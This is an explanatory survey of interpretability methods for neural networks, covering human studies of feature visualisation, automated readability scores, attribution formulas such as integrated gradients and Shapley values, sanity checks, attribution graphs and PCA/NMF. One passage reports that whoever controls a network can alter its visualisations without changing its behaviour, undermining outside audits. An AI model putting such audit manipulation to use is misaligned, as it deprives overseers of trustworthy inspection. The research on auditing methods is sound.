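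Participants also disagreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa never rose above 0.40, and participants who had seen synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. Two analysts who look at the same images may well describe the channel differently.

Averages hide large differences between channels. Participants found a channel that seemed to respond to a yellow-and-black pattern easy, but for most channels they scored close to chance or just above it. One limit of the test is that a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of an image that excites a channel. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest trying more complex changes and other networks.

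### Larger and newer networks

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether larger networks are easier to read. There was reason to hope so, because a network with more neurons has less need to use one neuron for several jobs, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions that resemble people's. The study covered nine vision models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed all their quality checks.

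On the easy version of the task, people scored around 80% with photographs, whichever model the units came from. Units were no easier to read in larger models or in models trained on more data, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than synthetic images across the models. With synthetic images, scores tended to fall as a model's classification accuracy rose.

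Synthetic images helped considerably more on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on the ordinary version. This fits the idea that such training removes some of the noise that activation maximisation exploits. But photographs were far more useful even for that network.

The settings may partly explain the poor result for synthetic images. Researchers had refined the method mainly on InceptionV1, so Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a procedure to adjust the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each model, but they couldn't reconsider every choice. They knew of no generally accepted method for vision transformers and rejected one published approach because they thought one of its steps was hard to justify.

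They also acknowledge that the networks might be perfectly understandable with a better explanation method, although they tested the two most widely used methods. Their experiment also depends on single units being the right thing to study. If a network stores a feature as a combination of neurons, a person could understand the combination and still do badly when tested on each neuron. None of the nine models is recent by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how readable the units of current systems are.

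### Measuring readability without participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The following year, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to a person.

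The program faces the same choice between two photographs. For each one, it compares the photograph with the references:

Δ = average similarity to the high-activation references − average similarity to the low-activation references

It then turns the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α × [Δ of the correct photograph − Δ of the other])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant α sets how strongly the difference in Δ affects p. The researchers chose α using 5% of the units that people had already tested. Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.7 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, so its Δ is 0.4. If the other photograph's similarities are 0.35 and 0.45, its Δ is −0.1. The difference is 0.5, and because it is positive, p is above one half. Averaging p over 20 such pairs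 gives the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The scores match people's performance closely. The correlation was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. The researchers estimate that random variation in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82 across units. They also used the score to predict which untested units people would find easiest and hardest, and picked 42 of each in each of two networks. A new group of 236 participants did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

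This is encouraging partly because earlier attempts had poor results. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automated measures with the results of human experiments and concluded that these measures did not represent what matters to people. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this problem by checking a score for one specific task against people's performance on it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also describes user studies to check its automated measures, which include how clear a unit's common theme is and whether the unit is polysemantic.

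The program let Zimmermann and colleagues score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less readable units (a correlation of about −0.5). The researchers who built the 2018 diagrams were therefore probably right that InceptionV1's neurons are unusually meaningful. If so, the early successes of activation visualisation came from an especially favourable case.

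The main results used photographs as references, so they show how well people can read units from dataset examples, and results with synthetic images may differ. A high score is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, since even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour. During training, the average score rose steeply in the first pass through the data and then declined. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to read.

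They also made a first attempt to score sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many researchers use them because they expect these directions to be clearer than neurons. On the vision model tested, scores for the directions and the neurons did not differ systematically.

### How a network processes a synthetic image

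People may struggle with synthetic images because these don't represent what the network normally does. Geirhos and colleagues examined this layer by layer in InceptionV1. They used the units of the last layer because each one stands for a class, so there is no doubt about what it should detect.

At every layer, they compared the activations for two images using a rank correlation, which is high when the two images put the layer's units in a similar order from weakest to strongest. They needed three averages: one for pairs of photographs from the same class, one for pairs from different classes, and one for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. They then rescaled the last of these:

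similarity = (synthetic with same class − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

A result of 1 means that a synthetic cat is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an aeroplane is. For example, if the correlations are 0.5 for two cats, 0.3 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 for a cat and a synthetic cat, the similarity is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

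The similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good synthetic image could differ from photographs in its fine textures and edges, but argue that it should still match them in the middle and later layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects and more complex concepts. They conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural images.

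That conclusion is a bit stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers tested one synthesis method on the output units of one network, and hidden units might behave differently because the path from the input to them is shorter. The rise in the last third also shows that the images have something in common with photographs by the time the network assigns a class. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on any new synthesis method, but caution that although failing it is evidence against a method, passing it doesn't prove the method trustworthy.

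### What the highest and lowest activations reveal about a unit

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of activation maximisation could guarantee a reliable account of a unit. They treated the unit as a function f that takes an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assumed that the method works perfectly and gives the analyst the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. The analyst may use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image from this information.

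An analyst who guesses that f(x) is halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem shows that, for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, another unit has the same two images and activations but makes the rule wrong by at least that amount on some input. A second theorem shows that the analyst often can't be sure whether f(x) is closer to f_max or to f_min.

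Two units can respond differently to the same image and still have identical visualisations. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂ between 0 (black) and 1 (fully bright). One unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are fully bright, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But when only the first pixel is fully bright and the second is black, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. A penalty on brightness would make the two synthetic images differ, as in the earlier two-pixel example, but an analyst could read the weights from them only if they already knew that each unit computes a weighted sum.

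The results depend on what the analyst knows about the unit beforehand:

| What the analyst knows | Can they predict f(x)? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that the unit is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| f is made of flat pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| f only ever moves in one direction as an input rises (monotonic) | No | No |
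| f is bowl-shaped (convex) | No | No |
| How fast f can change, at most | No | Only if the limit is low |
| f is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| f is a weighted sum with only one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| f never changes | Yes | Yes |

The theorems are about guarantees, so a single input that breaks a prediction is enough to disprove one, even if that input looks like static and no camera would produce it. The theorems still allow useful predictions about typical photographs, and participants in the experiments did beat chance. However, making the images sharper or more natural will not make the highest and lowest activations sufficient on their own for a guarantee.

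Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualisations almost at will without noticeably affecting how it handles ordinary photographs. The visualisations are therefore a poor basis for an outside audit.

They nevertheless call activation maximisation a useful tool for analysing hidden layers. They advise using it to explore a network and form hypotheses, confirming those hypotheses in some other way, and looking at dataset photographs as well. *Feature Visualization* had similarly stated in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The theorems are therefore a stronger argument against people who treat a synthetic image as proof than against the researchers who developed the method.

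### Whether better images help people more

Fel and colleagues, who developed MACO, also tested it on people. Their 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which would activate a unit more strongly. The units came from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Some participants saw MACO images, some saw images made with the 2017 Fourier method, and some saw no visualisations. MACO came in two versions, one of which faded out the parts of the image that had mattered least during optimisation.

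The faded version roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with seeing no images, and the plain version multiplied them by about two and a half. Both versions beat the Fourier method, which was not significantly better than no images. People found the vision transformer harder to understand than the other two networks, whichever images they saw. The improvement over the Fourier method is good evidence that some of the earlier disappointing results came from a particular synthesis method and would not apply to every later method.

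It doesn't overturn the result of Borowski and colleagues, though, because no group saw photographs as references. The test also covered only output units, for 19 classes such as broccoli, peacock and cowboy boot. An analyst already knows what those units should detect, and the word "broccoli" might have helped participants as much as any picture. Analysts most need help with hidden units, which have no labels to start from.

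The score without images also depends heavily on the design of the test. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, and participants who saw no images were right 83% of the time. One of the squares often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

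Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something odd, an accurate image of what activates it may have to look unnatural, and measures that reward realism would score that image lower. The same caution applies to VITAL: CLIP can label its images, which shows that they are recognisable, at least to another model, but this doesn't test whether a person who has seen one can predict what the neuron will do.

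## How neuron attribution credits neurons for an output

A neuron that detects floppy ears may activate strongly on a photograph of a Labrador and still have almost no effect on the label the network outputs. Different formulas for estimating this effect can give the same neuron very different scores, mainly because each compares the network's actual state with a different alternative.

### Four formulas for credit

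Let f be the output, for example the raw score for "Labrador retriever", and let a₁, a₂, … aₙ be the activations of the neurons in one layer. The simplest estimate, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used for its diagrams, is activation times gradient:

credit of neuron i = aᵢ × ∂f/∂aᵢ

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation predicts how much the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant. This takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron in the layer.

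Ablation makes the change instead of predicting it. The analyst switches the neuron off, runs the network again and records the difference:

credit of neuron i = f(a) − f(a with aᵢ set to 0)

Measuring each neuron's effect by switching it off takes a separate run per neuron, and the analyst has to choose what "off" means. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared fixing neurons at zero with fixing them at their average activation. Surprisingly, using the average reduced the network's accuracy more.

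Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path instead of using its value at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline a′, which stands for the absence of any evidence, to the actual activations a:

credit of neuron i = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(a′ + α(a − a′))/∂aᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The credits always add up to f(a) − f(a′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the formula for inputs such as pixels, but it works equally well for neurons in a hidden layer.

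Shapley values come from the study of how to divide a shared cost or profit fairly. The analyst starts with every neuron at its baseline, switches the neurons to their actual activations one at a time, and notes how much the output rises at each step. The credit is a neuron's average rise over all possible orders:

credit of neuron i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [f(earlier neurons and i on) − f(earlier neurons on)]

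These credits are also complete. Ten neurons already have 3,628,800 possible orders, so tools such as SHAP approximate the average.

If the output is just a weighted sum of the activations, all four formulas agree as long as the baseline is zero.

### Two neurons that do the same job

The formulas disagree as soon as the output levels off. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose output is

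f = min(1, a₁ + a₂), with a₁ = a₂ = 1.

Suppose a₁ detects a left ear and a₂ a right ear, and either ear is enough for the highest possible "dog" score. The activations sum to 2, but the output stops rising at 1, so a small change in either activation has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is activation times gradient for each neuron. Ablation also gives each neuron a score of 0, because switching off one leaves the output at min(1, 1) = 1.

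Integrated gradients start from (0, 0) and raise both activations, α, together from 0 to 1. The output is min(1, 2α), so each gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half. Each neuron gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Shapley values average each neuron's contribution over the two orders in which the neurons can be added. The first neuron raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each neuron gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

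| Method | Credit for a₁ | Credit for a₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Switching off either neuron alone changes nothing, but switching off both takes the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation. The zeros in the first two rows correctly give the effect of removing each neuron alone, but they are misleading about where the score came from because they can suggest that neither neuron matters.

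Activation times gradient can also give too much credit. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a rectified linear unit with a bias of −10, which outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. For an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1 but the gradient is 1, so the formula credits the input with 10.1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero credit it with 0.1.

Saturation is a case of interaction, where the effect of one neuron depends on another. If a network outputs min(a₁, a₂) and both activations are 1, ablating either neuron reduces the output to 0. Ablation therefore credits each neuron with 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1. An analyst could look for interactions by ablating groups of neurons, but the 528 channels of InceptionV1's module 4d form 139,128 pairs, not counting larger groups.

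The two complete methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for min(a₁, a₂) with activations of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to a₁, the smaller activation, while Shapley values give each neuron half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of formula. In the two-ears example, suppose the analyst uses the average activations, (0.5, 0.5), as the baseline. The output there is already 1, so there is no change in output to divide between the neurons, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values now give each neuron a credit of 0. A black baseline causes a similar problem in photographs. Integrated gradients give a black pixel no credit because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the network's output depends on detecting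 a black nose.

Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to use axioms to choose a formula, because they couldn't find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a strange network. Their axioms include completeness and the requirement that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. Others later found counterexamples to the paper's claims that its axioms single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved its uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. But these proofs can't show that the axioms suit an analyst's question.

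### Conductance, the version for hidden neurons

A baseline is easier to choose for an image than for a hidden layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, therefore keep the path in the input, fading the photograph in from black, and measure how much of the credit passes through each hidden neuron. They call this quantity conductance. For a hidden neuron y, an input x with pixels xᵢ and a baseline image x′, it is

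conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The first gradient measures how the output responds to the neuron, and the second measures how the neuron responds to the pixel. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the curved path that the hidden activations follow as the image fades in.

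The shape of this path can change how much credit each neuron gets. If the two ear detectors rise together from 0 to 1, each has a conductance of 0.5. If a₁ reaches 1 before a₂ begins to rise, a₁ gets all the credit. The final activations and the output are the same in both cases.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on InceptionV1 with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they ablated the ten highest-scoring channels one by one and compared each channel's score with the resulting fall in the class score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient and only 0.07 for activation alone. How strongly a neuron fires may therefore be a poor guide to how much it matters to the output.

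They argue that the comparison unfairly favours activation times gradient, because removing one channel is much like taking a gradient. The two-ear example supports this, since removing one channel and activation times gradient both give 0 there, and so would agree perfectly while missing the same thing. When they removed channels together, in order of conductance, the network changed its label after an average of 3.7 channels, and only three photographs needed more than ten.

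In another test, they used each method to pick a few channels and trained a classifier on those channels alone to tell five classes apart. Averaged over four sets of classes, five channels chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation. With twenty channels, the gap was smaller, with conductance at 88% and activation times gradient at 84%. Conductance is probably better for picking a very short list of channels, but it took far more computing, which is why the ablation test stopped at 100 photographs.

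### Replacing the network's weights with random numbers

Most research on whether attributions are reliable has used saliency maps. It is still relevant to hidden neurons because the formulas are the same.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the saliency maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should look very different after the replacement. They randomised Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, from the top down in 17 steps until no trained weights were left. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

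The plain gradient passed. So did Grad-CAM, which is close to neuron attribution because it scores whole channels. It averages the gradient over a channel's positions to get a weight wₖ, then combines the channels' activation maps Aₖ into a heatmap:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ)

The rectified linear function (ReLU) sets negative values to zero, so only positive evidence remains. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

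Integrated gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. After several layers had been randomised, a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the maps. However, the pattern of positive and negative scores had almost nothing in common with the original pattern as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remains visible because both formulas multiply by the input. For example, in an image of a digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero and gets zero credit whatever the gradient, so the shape of the digit appears in the map. In the same way, activation times gradient can never give credit to a hidden neuron whose activation is zero, and a heatmap of the scores may follow the activations even if the gradients are meaningless.

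The researchers also trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Maps made with guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that doesn't use a neural network, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A map that looks sensible is therefore poor evidence of how a network works.

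*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the images. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to identify one or the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test, so its 2018 failure is weaker evidence against it than it first seemed.

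Researchers still use the original test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low rank correlation between a vision transformer's saliency maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still credit the wrong regions.

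### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that should have identical explanations. The first classified images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the change. The networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every image, with 98.3% accuracy.

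The plain gradient gave identical maps for both networks, but input times gradient didn't. Suppose the gradient is 2 at every pixel. In the first network, a white stroke gets 1 × 2 = 2 and the black background gets 0. In the second, the stroke has the value 0 and gets 0, while the background gets −1 × 2 = −2, so the map now highlights the space around the digit instead of the digit.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero failed for the same reason, but gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, whatever number represented black. The researchers then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again adjusting the biases to compensate. Integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. The researchers could also design a shift, based on a hand-drawn cat, that put a misleading picture in the explanation for a digit.

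This result depends partly on the choice of baseline. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so a zero baseline compares the image with black in one and white in the other. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well would leave the attributions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between the image and the baseline. But an analyst can make that correction only if they know how the data was prepared. Choosing a baseline is slightly easier for hidden neurons, since zero naturally means that a rectified linear unit is off.

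### Whether the neurons that respond to one class matter more

Analysts naturally spend their time on neurons with a clear label, and it would be convenient if these were also the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They measured how strongly each neuron or channel favoured one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then ablated the neurons and recorded how much worse the network performed.

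Selective neurons mattered no more than the rest. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, meaning that less selective channels tended to matter more. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on selective neurons, including activation maximisation, could mislead.

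A neuron can be easy to interpret without being selective for a class, though. A vertical-edge detector has a clear function but gets a low selectivity score because it responds to almost every class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites another study, which found that removing neurons tuned to particular edge orientations did more harm than removing less tuned ones.

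As in the two-ear example, if several neurons detect dogs, removing just one may have no effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a follow-up study that removed several neurons at once and suggested that selectivity is beneficial. To avoid the problem with ablating single neurons, Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks don't need selective neurons and sometimes do better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter for learning in the first passes through the data. A network may therefore contain "dog" neurons that were useful during training but are no longer needed.

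### What complete attributions cannot guarantee

A feature's positive credit may not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for complete methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, inferring this from the credit can be no better than guessing.

An input's credit does not determine how a small change to that input would affect the output. Suppose a network has one input x, and its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. Completeness requires the credit for x to be 1, however the output varies in between. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, increasing x further would raise it. If it climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 1, increasing x would lower it. If it levels off long before x = 1, a small change would have no effect.

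The theorem covers any number of features and rests on these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline isn't confined to the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.
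- The network could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones made of flat pieces joined together. Rectified linear networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises with x" and "falls with x". Let p be the guaranteed chance of being right when the first is true, and q the guaranteed chance when the second is true. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher sum than a coin toss.

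This result is about the worst case, like the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues about synthetic images. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each, they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, although the experiments tested single pixels, whose individual effects few analysts need to know.

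They recommend deciding exactly what the question is, then running the network many times with the relevant feature changed. For a hidden neuron, this means setting its activation to several values instead of only to zero. The theorem doesn't make the original scores wrong, since they still divide up the difference between the baseline and the actual output, but they don't show what would happen if the feature were changed.

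*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, complete means that the ranking covers every feature. Suppose income and house price carry nearly the same information. One network may rely mostly on income, while another, equally accurate, relies on house price. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. This matters to someone who wants to draw conclusions about income itself, but less to an analyst who is studying one finished network and doesn't need the ranking to hold for others.

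### How far the defence of adjacent layers reaches

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* anticipated part of this criticism. It argues that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded because the mapping between them is "essentially linear". For layers further apart, it offers only the informal observation that attributions to high-level features were much more consistent than attributions to the input.

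The argument about adjacent layers holds for the weighted sum inside a neuron. In the earlier example of a neuron with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, the inputs contribute exactly 1.0, −0.8 and 0.1, and the bias brings the sum to 0.4. Every formula gives these contributions if the baseline is zero.

Applying the rectified linear function to the sum is enough to make ablation and activation times gradient give different credits. Ablating the first input lowers the sum from 0.4 to −0.6, but the activation only falls from 0.4 to 0. Ablation therefore gives the input a credit of 0.4, while activation times gradient still gives it 1.0.

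Chaining accurate steps doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. A network can compute min(1, a₁ + a₂) with a hidden neuron h = ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂) and an output of 1 − h. When both activations are 1, the sum inside h is −1, and each input neuron correctly gets credit for lowering it by 1. But h is 0, so activation times gradient gives it no credit for the output, and multiplying the steps leaves both input neurons with none.

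The defence is strongest at the end of InceptionV1, where only averaging and a weighted sum separate the last module from the raw class scores. Attribution is exact there, and the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues don't hold because a weighted sum is too simple for their counterexamples. However, some of the best-known diagrams in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* attribute class scores to module 4d, which has three more modules after it. For those diagrams, readers have to rely on the reported experience or check the attributions by ablation.

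### Attribution graphs in language models

In transformers, even neighbouring layers can have a strongly nonlinear relationship, because the activations also determine how much information self-attention moves between words. Changing one activation can therefore alter both the information and where it goes.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs, which make the steps linear on purpose. They first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that uses a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For one particular prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and certain scaling factors fixed at the values they actually took. The sum inside each feature is now a weighted sum of earlier features, so the direct contribution of one feature to another is

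contribution = activation of the earlier feature × effective weight between the two

This is activation times gradient again, in conditions where it is exact. The computer draws a graph from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word, with active features as points and their contributions as arrows, and removes the weakest points and arrows. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph for one Claude model included Texas features between the Dallas features and those for the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones related to California, the model answered Sacramento.

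The arrows describe the replacement model, and the original might work differently. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another, which may be the most interesting part on some prompts.

### After the computer has produced the scores

An analyst's first decision is often how to add up the attributions. Dhamdhere and colleagues sum conductance over all the positions in a channel. If a channel contributes +3 in one corner of the image and −3 in another, its total is 0, so it appears to have no effect even though it changed the score in both places. Ignoring the signs would rank the channel highly but hide that it raised the score in one corner and lowered it in the other.

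The analyst also has to decide how many neurons to list. For image classification, Dhamdhere and colleagues could account for a label with five to ten of the roughly 5,500 channels. In a network that judges whether a review is positive or negative, they found that a much larger share of the channels influenced each answer and that the network's behaviour was redundant. A cut-off of ten would have been badly misleading for this second network, though reasonable for the first. Two quick checks are to ablate the selected neurons as a group and to ablate all the others, which shows whether the selected ones are enough by themselves.

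Someone also has to work out what the high-scoring neurons do. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for language networks that ranks neurons automatically and lets the user ablate them. To interpret a highly ranked neuron, the user looks at the words that activate it most and at its activations across a text. Dhamdhere and colleagues did much the same with images. They described one influential InceptionV1 channel as highlighting glare and another as highlighting red regions, and illustrated each with two photographs.

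## How dimensionality reduction replaces neurons with groups and directions

A high attribution score is hard to interpret when the neuron responds to several unrelated things. If the InceptionV1 channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars raised the score for some label, the attribution alone wouldn't show whether it was responding to an animal or a car. *Feature Visualization* took polysemantic neurons like this one as a sign that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

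The alternative is to study directions in activation space, which can combine any number of neurons. For example, the same researchers added together a neuron that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics, and the synthetic image for the combination was a black-and-white mosaic.

Early findings conflicted on whether neurons are easier to interpret than directions picked at random. Christian Szegedy and others reported in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful, while David Bau, Bolei Zhou and others later found that neurons were interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* fits both reports, because it found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. The random directions it illustrates were hand-picked. Whether neurons have any reason to line up with meaningful features depends partly on the architecture.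 These results may also be a warning that people can find a theme in the pictures for an arbitrary mixture of hundreds of neurons.

Dimensionality reduction calculates groups or directions from the activations instead of picking them at random.

### Principal components

Suppose an image has three positions, and a layer has three channels that detect floppy ears, fur and wheels:

| | Ears | Fur | Wheels |
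|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The ear channel is always twice as active as the fur channel, so one number could stand in for both.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which activations vary most. It takes a table like this one, with a row for each position or input and a column for each channel or neuron. The computer subtracts each column's average and then finds the direction w, of length 1, that maximises

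variance along w = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ · w)²

where xᵢ is one of the N rows after the subtraction. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on. If an analyst keeps only the first k components, they can reconstruct the table with a smaller squared error than any other k directions would allow.

Subtracting the column averages of 2, 1 and 1 from the table above gives the rows (0, 0, −1), (2, 1, −1) and (−2, −1, 2). The first component points along (6, 3, −5) and accounts for 15/16 of the variance, or about 94%. A single number per position therefore describes almost all the variation in the table, but it measures ears and fur minus wheels. The analyst has to name something that is high for dogs and low for cars, although the network may not treat dogs and cars as opposites.

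PCA also ranks directions by variance, which may not match how much they affect the rest of the network. Suppose one neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.01, while an uncorrelated neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 5. The first neuron can change the result by only 0.1 and the second by 5, but PCA ranks the first neuron higher.

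### Groups without negative numbers

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes the same table as a sum of groups and never subtracts anything. If A is the table, NMF looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that minimise

the sum of squared differences between A and W × H, with every number in W and H at least 0.

H lists how much each channel belongs to each group, and W lists how strongly each group is present at each position. The analyst chooses the number of groups. With two groups, the example has an exact solution:

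(2, 1, 0) = 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 3)

(4, 2, 0) = 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 3)

(0, 0, 3) = 0 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 3)

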